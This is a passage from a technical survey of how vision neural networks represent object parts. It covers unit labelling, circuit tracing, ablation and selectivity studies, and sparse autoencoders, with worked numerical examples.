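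Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, because single concepts are still permitted. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the unit computes the formula. An "or" is especially hard to interpret. It may mean that the unit responds to two unrelated things, which would make it polysemantic, or that the two things share a property for which the list has no word. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. "Wheel or leg or paw" describes it accurately, but the filter may contain three detectors or a single detector for whatever touches the ground.

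### Automatic labels for newer models

Most of these measurements concern networks from 2012 to 2015. Since then, researchers have moved on to vision transformers and have largely replaced fixed lists of concepts with models that connect images and language. One widely used method, CLIP-Dissect, records which images activate a unit, then uses CLIP, a model trained to pair pictures with text, to find the word or phrase that best matches them. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies this method to the layers of several vision transformers. Because CLIP-Dissect labels every unit, even when no label fits well, the study sets a minimum similarity and analyses only the units above it. The percentage of units labelled therefore depends on that minimum, as the counts in network dissection depend on the 4 per cent threshold.

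A label made in this way needs a test that doesn't reuse the images that produced it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one. A text-to-image model generates pictures for every candidate label, and the experimenters measure the unit's average activation on each set. If a is the average for the label under test, and a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest averages over all labels, the score is

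(a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

Suppose a unit averages 6 on generated ears, 8 on generated whiskers and 1 on generated teapots, and these are the only labels. "Ear" then scores 0.71 and "whisker" scores 1. This improves on looking at the top ten photographs because a label can score low. But the score is relative, so some label always scores 1, and a unit with averages of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.01 would get the same scores even though it hardly responds to anything. Like the overlap score, this score ranks labels but doesn't show that the best one fits the unit well.

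Human judgement remains the usual standard for judging explanations of units. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses crowd workers to compare five of the best methods for explaining units in vision models, with a design that reduced the estimated cost from 108,000 dollars to 720. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, clearly performed best. This agrees with Mu and Andreas's argument that a single name is usually too simple. Phrases such as "the ear unit" can therefore mislead, because the best available description would more often be something like "ears, and to a lesser extent pointed leaves".

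Two studies from April 2026 continue this work. *LINE* uses a language model to propose and revise labels for units in a vision transformer and in DINOv3, a recent vision model. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* tests whether labels improve when the labelling model also receives contrasting examples. It tests this on filters in older convolutional networks and on features that a sparse autoencoder finds across many units.

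Unlike network dissection, these newer methods don't use the location of a unit's activation within an image, which makes it harder to tell part detectors from object detectors. *LINE* pools a unit's activations over all positions into one number per image, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* averages over positions in its convolutional networks. Nearly every photograph of a cat's ear is also a photograph of a cat, so an ear detector and a cat detector produce almost the same numbers. Contrasting examples could separate them if they included cats whose ears are out of view. Network dissection's overlap score separates them more directly, because an ear detector is active on the ear and not on the cat's back.

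It is still unclear whether units in current vision models detect parts better than AlexNet's did. Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement up to 2023, and later tests of labels measure only how well a description fits a unit compared with other descriptions. Answering the question would require repeating the 2016 measurement on a current model, with outlined parts and a count of false alarms, and comparing the results with the earlier ones, such as 20.3 for cats' ears.

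## How parts are combined, and what removing units does

A network can contain a unit for wheels and a later unit for cars without using the first to compute the second. Bau and colleagues counted the part and object units in each layer, but these counts don't show whether the object units use the part units. The weights between two units help to show this, because they determine how much the activation of one raises or lowers the activation of the other. Circuit tracing studies these connections. A circuit is a small set of units or features from successive layers and the weights that link them. Ablation means switching units off and measuring what the network can no longer do.

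### Reading the weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced circuits by hand in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They worked out what the units in neighbouring layers respond to, then examined the weights between them. In a convolutional layer, the weights from one unit to another form a small grid, for example 5 by 5. The earlier unit's activity raises the later unit's activation at positions where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative.

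The simplest case Olah and colleagues describe is a unit that detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Its input comes mainly from earlier units that detect shorter, cruder curves. The positive weights from an early unit to a late unit of the same orientation lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late unit is therefore most active when many short segments line up along a longer arc. Early units for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. To check this interpretation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to carry out the algorithm they had inferred, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

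The dog-head circuit spans four layers. GoogLeNet has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog and has many units for dogs' eyes, snouts, fur and heads. Olah and colleagues found that for three layers it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activations for a right-facing one. One pair of units responds to a head joined to a neck, and the positive weights from the head unit lie only on the side where the head should be. At the end of the circuit, units with positive weights from both pathways respond to heads facing either way. Their positive weights extend in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts of both kinds of head converge on the same point.

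To see what the negative weights do, let l be 1 if the left-facing evidence is present and 0 otherwise, and define r the same way for the right-facing evidence. Suppose the two pathways compute max(0, l − r) and max(0, r − l), and a later unit adds the results. The later unit outputs 1 for either kind of head alone and 0 if both kinds of evidence occur at the same place. Olah and colleagues accordingly describe the circuit as having some of the properties of an exclusive "or".

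This final step is the clearest known example of pooling. It has the same form as the story of the short-haired and long-haired cats, and again the later unit has no error to correct. The negative weights between the pathways are perhaps a better candidate for correction. If a left-facing dog weakly activates the right-facing pathway, these weights reduce that false response in the next layer. How much this matters depends on how often the wrong pathway is active, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

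The car detector is in a middle layer called mixed4c. Its weights are positive for window units at the top of its grid and for wheel units at the bottom. Suppose windows count +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and wheels the reverse. A car the right way up then gives a sum of 2, while the same parts upside down give −2, which the rectified linear unit turns into 0. A real unit's weights are less regular, but they also encode which parts the detector uses and where in the grid each part raises its activation.

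This is better evidence for the part hierarchy than pictures of single units, because it concerns how one layer computes its activations from those of another. It still depends on the units being named correctly. Those names come partly from optimised images and from the photographs that activate a unit most, and tests on the same network found that such pictures don't reliably show what activates a unit moderately. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, even for curves. They say they will test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but they report only what they found by reading them.

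### Units that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in GoogLeNet, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and is the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the three share some subtle property, because the images optimised to activate the unit contain distinct eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies.

The car circuit suggests how such units arise. The network computes a fairly pure car detector in mixed4c, then spreads the car feature over several units in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets a network store more features than it has units.

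Later layers can recover the car as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Suppose that three units each have an activation of 1 for a different breed of dog, and that a car gives all three an activation of 0.5. A later unit that computes max(0, sum − 1) outputs 0.5 for the car and 0 for a single dog. But two dogs of different breeds would make it output 1, falsely indicating a car.

Polysemantic units make circuits harder to interpret, since a positive weight from 4e:55 could carry evidence for a cat, a car or both. They also make ablation results harder to interpret. If removing 4e:55 makes a network worse at recognising cats, the cause could be the loss of the unit's response to cat faces, the loss of its response to cat legs, or interference that its response to cars used to cancel.

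### Tracing connections automatically

Following every connection by hand takes a very long time, so later researchers automated it. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) describes a method that finds concepts in each layer of a trained network and estimates how much each contributes to the concepts in later layers. The method doesn't need a predefined list of concepts, and its concepts are patterns across a whole layer, so superposition is less of an obstacle.

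The method starts with a set of photographs of one class, such as tow trucks. It divides each photograph into regions where the activations of a high layer are similar, then subdivides these regions using the activations of the layer below, and so on down the network. Next, it blanks out everything but one region to remove the influence of the surroundings, and runs the image through the network again. Regions that produce similar activations form a cluster, and the centre of the cluster is the concept.

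To connect an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate regions showing the earlier concept from random images. This gives a direction in the earlier layer's space of activations. They then test, for every region that shows the later concept, whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the connection is

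(regions where the step brings it closer) / (all regions showing the later concept)

If a step towards "wheel" helps in 80 of 100 regions showing a wheel on a road, the weight is 0.8. The weight measures how consistently the earlier concept helps, so a connection that helps only slightly in every region would get the maximum of 1.

In a VGG-16 network, the concept "wheel on the road" in the ninth layer drew on separate concepts for wheels and for asphalt in the eighth. The final answer, "tow truck", drew on two concepts, one for the truck and one for its surroundings, which included road, trees, people and the car being towed. Across ten randomly chosen classes and three networks, the number of concepts per layer peaked at around 20 between 30 and 40 per cent of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background.

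GoogLeNet's last layers had one concept for blue jays and another for other kinds of jay, and both contributed to the single label "jay". Both also drew on a concept for bird parts in an earlier layer. So a trained network can represent two subgroups of a class separately and pool them only at the output, which bears on the cat example.

Kowal and colleagues also traced an error in a ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers and residual connections, which had classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They compared regions of the photograph with the concepts the network uses for each class. The wheels and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four analysed layers onward. Here the later layers passed on a misleading intermediate result instead of correcting it. One photograph can't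 show how often this happens, and Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood may have caused the error.

Two tests of the method support the map as a whole. Suppressing the concepts it found reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, on average over 50 classes. Concepts with strong paths to a class also tended to produce a high score for that class when the network was given only their regions. Testing a claim about one connection, such as the one between wheels and wheels on roads, requires removing the earlier concept and measuring the effect on the later one.

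### Circuits in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) replaces the activations at every layer with features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. People inspected 6,600 of these features in three models: a vision transformer trained on labelled images, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Early features mostly responded to colours and lines, and later ones to parts and objects. In the model trained on labelled images, one feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many animals.

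To find a circuit for a class, the method selects the features in the last layer that most affect the class's score. It then selects the features in the previous layer that most affect those features, and repeats this step back to the first layer. It estimates each effect from gradients, which is much faster than removing features one at a time.

The study then checks how well the circuit alone reproduces the score. If the whole model gives a class a score of 10, an empty circuit gives 2 and the selected circuit gives 9.5, the selected circuit's faithfulness is (9.5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 94 per cent. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet photographs was 94.1 per cent for the vision transformer, 85.1 for DINOv2 and 82.3 for CLIP. Random sets of features reached about 30 per cent or less. Circuits of single units did much worse than circuits of features, at 61.4,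 42.8 and 32.4 per cent respectively.

A high faithfulness score means that the selected features are enough to produce the answer, but the early ones might not cause the later ones. The study therefore switched off the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. They weakened by about 54 per cent on average in all three models, against 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. The connections are real, but the gap between the chosen and random circuits is much smaller than it was for faithfulness. The figures also average over all kinds of feature, so they don't measure connections from parts to wholes separately.

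In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) traced a different kind of connection, the links between components of a vision transformer. These components are attention heads, which move information between patches of the image, and blocks that process each patch separately. All of them add their outputs to a running total, as with the residual connections described earlier. To decide which links belong in the circuit, Żukowska and colleagues take a photograph of, say, a zebra and a copy in which an image generator has painted over the animal with background. They go through the links one by one, replacing what each carries with what it carried for the painted copy. If the class score hardly changes, they leave the link out of the circuit.

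They report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods, and they also used the circuits to change the model's behaviour. CLIP sometimes classifies a picture by words added to it, and suppressing the circuit for this reduced the problem. Such a circuit shows the route by which information about the zebra reaches the output, but not whether that information is about stripes, ears or the whole animal, because it links components rather than named features.

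Researchers have since extended tracing to models that handle both images and language. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds circuits for recognising and counting objects in Google's Gemma 3 and confirms by intervention that they affect the output. It also reports that in tasks needing further processing, such as arithmetic, one often can't tell whether a feature takes part in a computation or represents its result. This difficulty matters for any part hierarchy. Time is less of an obstacle than it was. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) needed about 320 hours of computing on graphics processors for all its work on two vision transformers, whereas Olah and colleagues refer to thousands of hours spent studying individual units.

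### Removing the units that matter to a scene

Even a correctly traced circuit might contribute little to the answer if the network has other ways of reaching it. Bau and colleagues measured the contribution of units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier. They set each unit's output to zero, one at a time, without retraining the network, and recorded how much worse the network became at telling a given scene from all the others.

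The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. In a network for scenes, these objects serve as parts, as ears and paws would in a network for animals. Removing all four units lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The table shows the effect of removing larger sets of the layer's 512 units.

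| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts without the 20 units, and with only those 20 it recognised them almost as well as before. The pattern held for the other scenes too. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result isn't due to choosing units that happened to matter for the test photographs. The result agrees with the earlier finding that AlexNet relied mostly on about nine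 of its 256 filters to recognise a given kind of object.

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many scenes matched named concepts better than units important to one scene or none. This suggests that more useful units tend to have more recognisable meanings, a link other researchers had denied.

### Cat neurons and confusing neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

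(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average for all the other classes. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for everything scores 0. They then set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's loss on test images.

In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity and its importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar in a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding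 deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for a wider audience, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

In the same experiments, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more units from trained networks. Networks that had to memorise images with randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new data were also less affected by removing units than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on a few units may therefore be a symptom of overfitting. These results concern overfitting to the whole training set, not to a subgroup such as short-haired cats.

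Class selectivity can also differ considerably from selectivity for features such as object parts, which Morcos and colleagues point out they didn't measure. Four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 (cats, dogs, deer and horses) have prominent ears. A perfect ear detector could have an average activation of 1 for those four and 0 for the other six. Then μ_max is 1 and μ_rest is 3/9, so its class selectivity is only 0.5. By this measure, the ear detector would count as less interpretable than a unit that responded only to cats, although its meaning is just as clear.

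### One class and the average

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) explained in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* how single units can appear both important and unimportant. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

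When classes are equally large, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 23 points in one class out of 365, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, about three times as much, although no single class is noticeably affected. Ranking units by overall accuracy, or by average loss, therefore favours units with small effects on many classes over units with a large effect on a few.

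The same thing happened with classes other than beds. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer. In a version of AlexNet trained on objects, removing a wheel detector did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. Accuracy on a few unrelated classes usually rose slightly, which further hides the damage in the average. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that switching off a share of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 hurt some classes much more than others and improved a few.

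Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with selectivity and confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But removing those units reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class. A unit's match with a named concept also predicted how much its removal would harm a class, though less strongly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes. One would expect the same of part detectors, since many kinds of animal have ears.

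So the results are compatible, and the effects on single classes are more informative about parts. But they don't measure how much a network depends on a part, because the network may have several units for ears, for example, and removing one would then do little harm even if ears were indispensable. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

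### Training a network to do without selective units

A further limit of ablation is that it removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it. The result can't tell us whether a different network could have managed without such units from the start. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the loss during training:

loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity)

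With α at zero, training proceeds as usual. A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them.

An 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent without the extra term. Penalising selectivity until it fell to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent, and at a selectivity of 0.12 accuracy was no different from the original. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at a strong one accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2 percentage points in accuracy.

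The penalty wouldn't detect selectivity that had moved from single units into combinations of them, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for its most selective combination of units. The selectivity of that combination, which is the upper limit for the layer, fell as the penalty grew, so the training had reduced selectivity rather than only moving it into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the limit hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the layers just before the output have to make the classes separable.

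When Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues removed selective units from ordinary networks, performance on particular classes suffered badly. Leavitt and Morcos showed that training can also produce networks that work without selective units. The less selective networks coped better with blur and noise, but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images. Meta AI (2020), which presented Leavitt and Morcos's work to a wider audience, compared selective units to a car's exhaust, which goes with the car's movement but doesn't cause it. That comparison goes too far for ordinary networks, given the damage caused by removing their selective units.

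Although the study is about classes, its most extreme result is also relevant to parts. The perfect ear detector imagined above would have a selectivity of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The network's average selectivity was about 0.01, so very few of its units can have resembled that detector, yet it classified almost as well as before. Evidently, a network doesn't need dedicated ear units to recognise cats in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. An ear covers only a few pixels in pictures that small, so the conclusion may not hold for larger photographs, which show parts in more detail.

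### Whether the arrangement of parts matters

A network could detect ears, eyes and whiskers and still ignore where they are. Olah and colleagues remark that GoogLeNet could have recognised dogs' heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, and were surprised that it had learned to treat left-facing and right-facing heads separately. The circuits they describe show that some units are sensitive to how parts are arranged, but early experiments suggested that a network's final answer often didn't depend on the arrangement.

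Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit covers more than a small patch of the image. The network computes the evidence for each class in every patch separately and averages the results. It can detect an eye with fur around it, but not that the ears are above the whiskers. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, well above AlexNet's level. This shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of distant parts, but not that ordinary networks do so. Brendel and Bethge did find that networks such as VGG-16 behaved similarly to BagNets in several respects.

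Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched one or the other, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 about 22 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on images with randomly altered textures chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images, not the layered design. Kowal and colleagues later looked inside such networks and found that those trained on altered textures had fewer low-level concepts and combined them less than the originals did.

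A network that favours outline over texture could still be relying on fragments of the outline rather than the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested for this with pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to depict a different kind of object in each. A model scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across 86 models. A BagNet did no better than chance, while the best models were transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text, including DINOv2. When the researchers limited how far across the image attention could reach, the strong models lost this ability.

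The best vision models now use the arrangement of an object's parts, so the 2019 results on BagNets and texture no longer describe them. Current methods for tracing circuits are not well suited to finding out how the models use this arrangement. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, averages each feature over all positions in the image to keep its circuits small enough to read. Such a circuit can include a forehead feature but can't show that the forehead is above the eyes.

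## Part features spread across many units

AlexNet's best single filter for cats' ears had an AP of only 17.5, but the network may still have had good information about ears, because several units can carry information jointly even if each is a poor detector alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested combinations of filters, but not every weighted sum of the activations.

For example, suppose an ear adds 2 to the activation of both unit A and unit B, long fur adds 3 to A, and short fur adds 3 to B.

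| Patch of the photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear with long fur | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ear with short fur | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Long fur, no ear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Short fur, no ear | 0 | 3 | 3 |

No threshold on unit A separates ears from everything else, because a threshold low enough to include the short-haired ear also includes long fur without an ear. Suppose there are 20 patches: one long-haired ear, one short-haired ear, and 18 patches of long fur without ears. Unit A ranks the long-haired ear first and the short-haired ear last, so its AP is 55. The sum of the two activations ranks both ears first, so its AP is 100.

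If we plot each patch as a point with coordinates (A, B), adding an ear moves the point by (2, 2), whatever the fur looks like. The ear therefore corresponds to a diagonal direction in the plane, not to either axis. The same description applies to a layer with 768 units, where a direction is a list of 768 numbers.

A researcher with photographs labelled by whether they show an ear can look for such a direction by training a linear probe. But in a layer of 768 units, a probe can split almost any 769 photographs into any two groups, so it is evidence of an ear direction only if it also works on new photographs. Other methods find directions without ear labels, and the researcher then has to work out what each direction responds to.

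### How many filters it takes to recognise a cat

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for "grandmother cells", units that respond to every instance of one thing and to nothing else. They tested the 256 filters in the fifth layer of a version of AlexNet on cropped photographs of 20 kinds of object. They found filters close to this description for only a few kinds, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

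Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each kind of object on all 256 activations and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. They trained new classifiers on only the top filter, the top two, and so on. For cats, two filters gave half of the full performance and 20 gave 90 per cent. For cows, it took 15 filters to reach half and 100 to reach 90 per cent. Most kinds of object needed about 30 to 40 filters for 90 per cent, so they concluded that the layer mostly uses a distributed code, in which a group of units distinguishes a class that no single unit can.

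Which filters were active mattered much more than how strongly they were active. Replacing every positive activation in the fifth layer with 1 lowered average performance on a classification test only from 65.6 to 60.8.

These results concern whole objects and don't settle how parts are represented. The 20 filters for cats might include one that detects heads and several that detect fur, each reasonably well. Or each filter might respond to a mixture of features, so that heads and fur could be identified only from the group's combined responses. Both arrangements would need about 20 filters, but only in the second would someone examining one filter at a time miss a part such as an ear.

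### Clusters of activations as part detectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested groups of filters on parts directly. They ran cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time through a VGG-16 and recorded the activations of every filter in a middle layer at many positions. They divided the list of activations at each position by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), which keeps the proportions between filters but discards the overall strength. Then they clustered the lists by similarity.

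Wang and colleagues call the centre of each cluster a visual concept and use it as a part detector. The closer the activations at a position are to the centre, the more confident the detection. A detection counts as correct if it falls within 56 pixels of the labelled position, a generous margin in photographs whose shorter side is 224 pixels. The table gives the AP of the best filter and the best cluster for each labelled point on cars. The last column gives the AP of a linear classifier that they trained on labelled examples of the same activations.

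| Point on the car | Best single filter | Best cluster | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Windscreen | 44 | 51 | 65 |
| Rear window | 30 | 27 | 37 |
| Headlight | 38 | 41 | 76 |
| Rear light | 19 | 36 | 45 |
| Average of all seven points | 38 | 45 | 58 |

The headlight is the clearest case of a part that no single filter detects well. The best filter reached an AP of 38, but a weighted sum of all the filters reached 76, so the layer held far more information about headlights than any one filter did. For wheels, a single filter was enough for good detection.

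On a second dataset, with 35 labelled car parts, the best clusters averaged 53 and the best filters 36. The clusters scored higher even though there were fewer of them to choose from, 176 compared with 512 filters. But they had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues built them only from photographs of cars, while the filters are used to recognize a thousand classes.

Clusters and parts didn't match one to one. One cluster responded to both side windows and front windows, and several clusters could cover different regions of a single part. Many clusters responded to a part only when it was seen from one side. When Wang and colleagues tested each point on the car from its most favourable viewpoint, the average AP rose from 45 to 67 for clusters and from 38 to 58 for filters. They studied only vehicles, so their results don't show whether AlexNet's weak ear filters were part of a better ear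 detector.

Clustering also restricts each position to exactly one cluster. A patch showing an ear with long fur has to go with the ears, go with the long fur, or form its own cluster.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lets several features be present at once. It has a dictionary of directions d_1 to d_n, usually many more than the layer has units, and it describes the activations x at one position as a weighted sum of a few of them:

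x = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_n d_n + e

The offset b is the same for every input, and e is the error, the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce. The weights z_j are zero or positive, and nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Each direction with its weight is a feature. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, a single layer computes the weights:

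z = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

‖e‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

The squared error falls when the sum reproduces the activations more accurately. The second term falls when the weights are small and few of them are nonzero, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the weights without changing the sum by making the directions longer.

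In the two-unit example, the dictionary might have a direction for ears, (0.71, 0.71), one for long fur, (1, 0), and one for short fur, (0, 1). With no offset, the long-haired ear at (5, 2) is 2.83 times the ear direction plus 3 times the long-fur direction, and these weights add up to 5.83. It is also 5 times the long-fur direction plus 2 times the short-fur direction, but those weights add up to 7, so the penalty is smaller for the description that uses the ear direction.

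A bigger dictionary can undo this. Suppose it has room for a fourth direction, and training replaces the general ear direction with one for long-haired ears, (0.93, 0.37), and one for short-haired ears, (0.37, 0.93). The patch at (5, 2) now needs only one feature, with a weight of 5.39. The error is still zero and the penalty is lower, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for ears in general.

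This is called feature splitting. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists overly specific features among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. In the cat example, a dictionary may have separate features for the ears of short-haired and long-haired cats even though the activations contain a common ear direction. The split can come from the dictionary's size and the sparsity penalty, so it isn't evidence that the network separates the two kinds of cat.

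### How much the dictionary leaves out

Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a direct limit of about K active features per input. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, varied this limit for CLIP. The dictionary reproduced 31.3 per cent of the variation in the activations with one active feature, 66.8 per cent with 20 and 74.9 per cent with 50. Stricter limits gave features that were more clearly about one thing, and so easier to name, but left out more of the variation. If the missing part includes information about ears, inspecting the features will not reveal it.

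Pach and colleagues scored how consistently a feature responds to one kind of thing by comparing pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. The score is high if those images resemble each other. When people saw the top images for two features and chose the more focused set, their choice matched the score in 79 per cent of cases. When the dictionary had as many features as the layer had units, about 90 per cent of the features scored higher than the units, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. Scores rose overall until the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer and then fell, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing.

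This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders separate things that single units mix. It is weaker evidence about parts, because the score compares whole images. Like class selectivity, the score would probably be lower for an ear feature that is active for cats, horses and rabbits than for a feature that responds only to koalas.

### Rabbit ears, and whether they come back

A feature in one autoencoder's dictionary, such as an ear feature, often doesn't reappear when a second autoencoder is trained on the same activations. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders several times on DINOv2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They paired each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another, making the pairs as similar as possible, and averaged the cosine of the angle between paired directions. For a common kind of autoencoder, the average was 0.54, on a scale where 1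 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

They take this to mean that roughly half of the features recur and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish that, because it would also be 0.54 if every direction recurred but was rotated by 57 degrees. In either case, an ear feature found in a single run may exist partly by chance.

Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every direction to be an average of real activations:

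d_j = w_j1 c_1 + w_j2 c_2 + … + w_jm c_m

The c's are cluster centres that summarise the activations for the whole training set, and the w's are positive or zero and add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these weighted averages. It raised the stability score to 0.93 and reproduced the activations almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder (89.3 per cent of the variation against 89.5).

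Some of that stability comes from the method, since every run builds its directions from the same cluster centres, so a separate test is useful. Fel and colleagues made one from collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. For each object, they looked for the feature and threshold that best indicated whether it was in the collage. Always answering "absent" would be right in 56 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the set. Against that baseline, the common autoencoder did poorly on DINOv2, with 81 per cent accuracy, while both archetypal versions did well, with about 95 per cent.

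In DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder separated rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than the ordinary one did. This is the closest result to the cat-ear example, and it supports the idea that a dictionary can pick out ears as a separate feature, even in a network that never received the labels "rabbit" or "ear". But the evidence is a figure with example images, which can't show how many ears the feature misses or how often it is active elsewhere, so it isn't comparable with AlexNet's AP for cats' ears.

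### Features that look like parts and may not be

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used the same approach to build a much larger dictionary for DINOv2, with 32,000 features for a layer of 768 units. With about eight features active per image patch, the dictionary reproduces over 88 per cent of the variation.

A score measures how concentrated each direction is on a few units. A direction that involves a single unit scores 1, and a random direction scores about 0.2. The dictionary's directions were only slightly more concentrated than random ones, so a search through single units would miss most of these features. This result is partly due to the method, which averages real activations. Real activations rarely involve only one unit, so their averages are unlikely to.

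To find out which features matter for recognising a class, Fel and colleagues used a linear readout. If the readout gives each unit a weight, and w is the list of those weights, then the score for the class is

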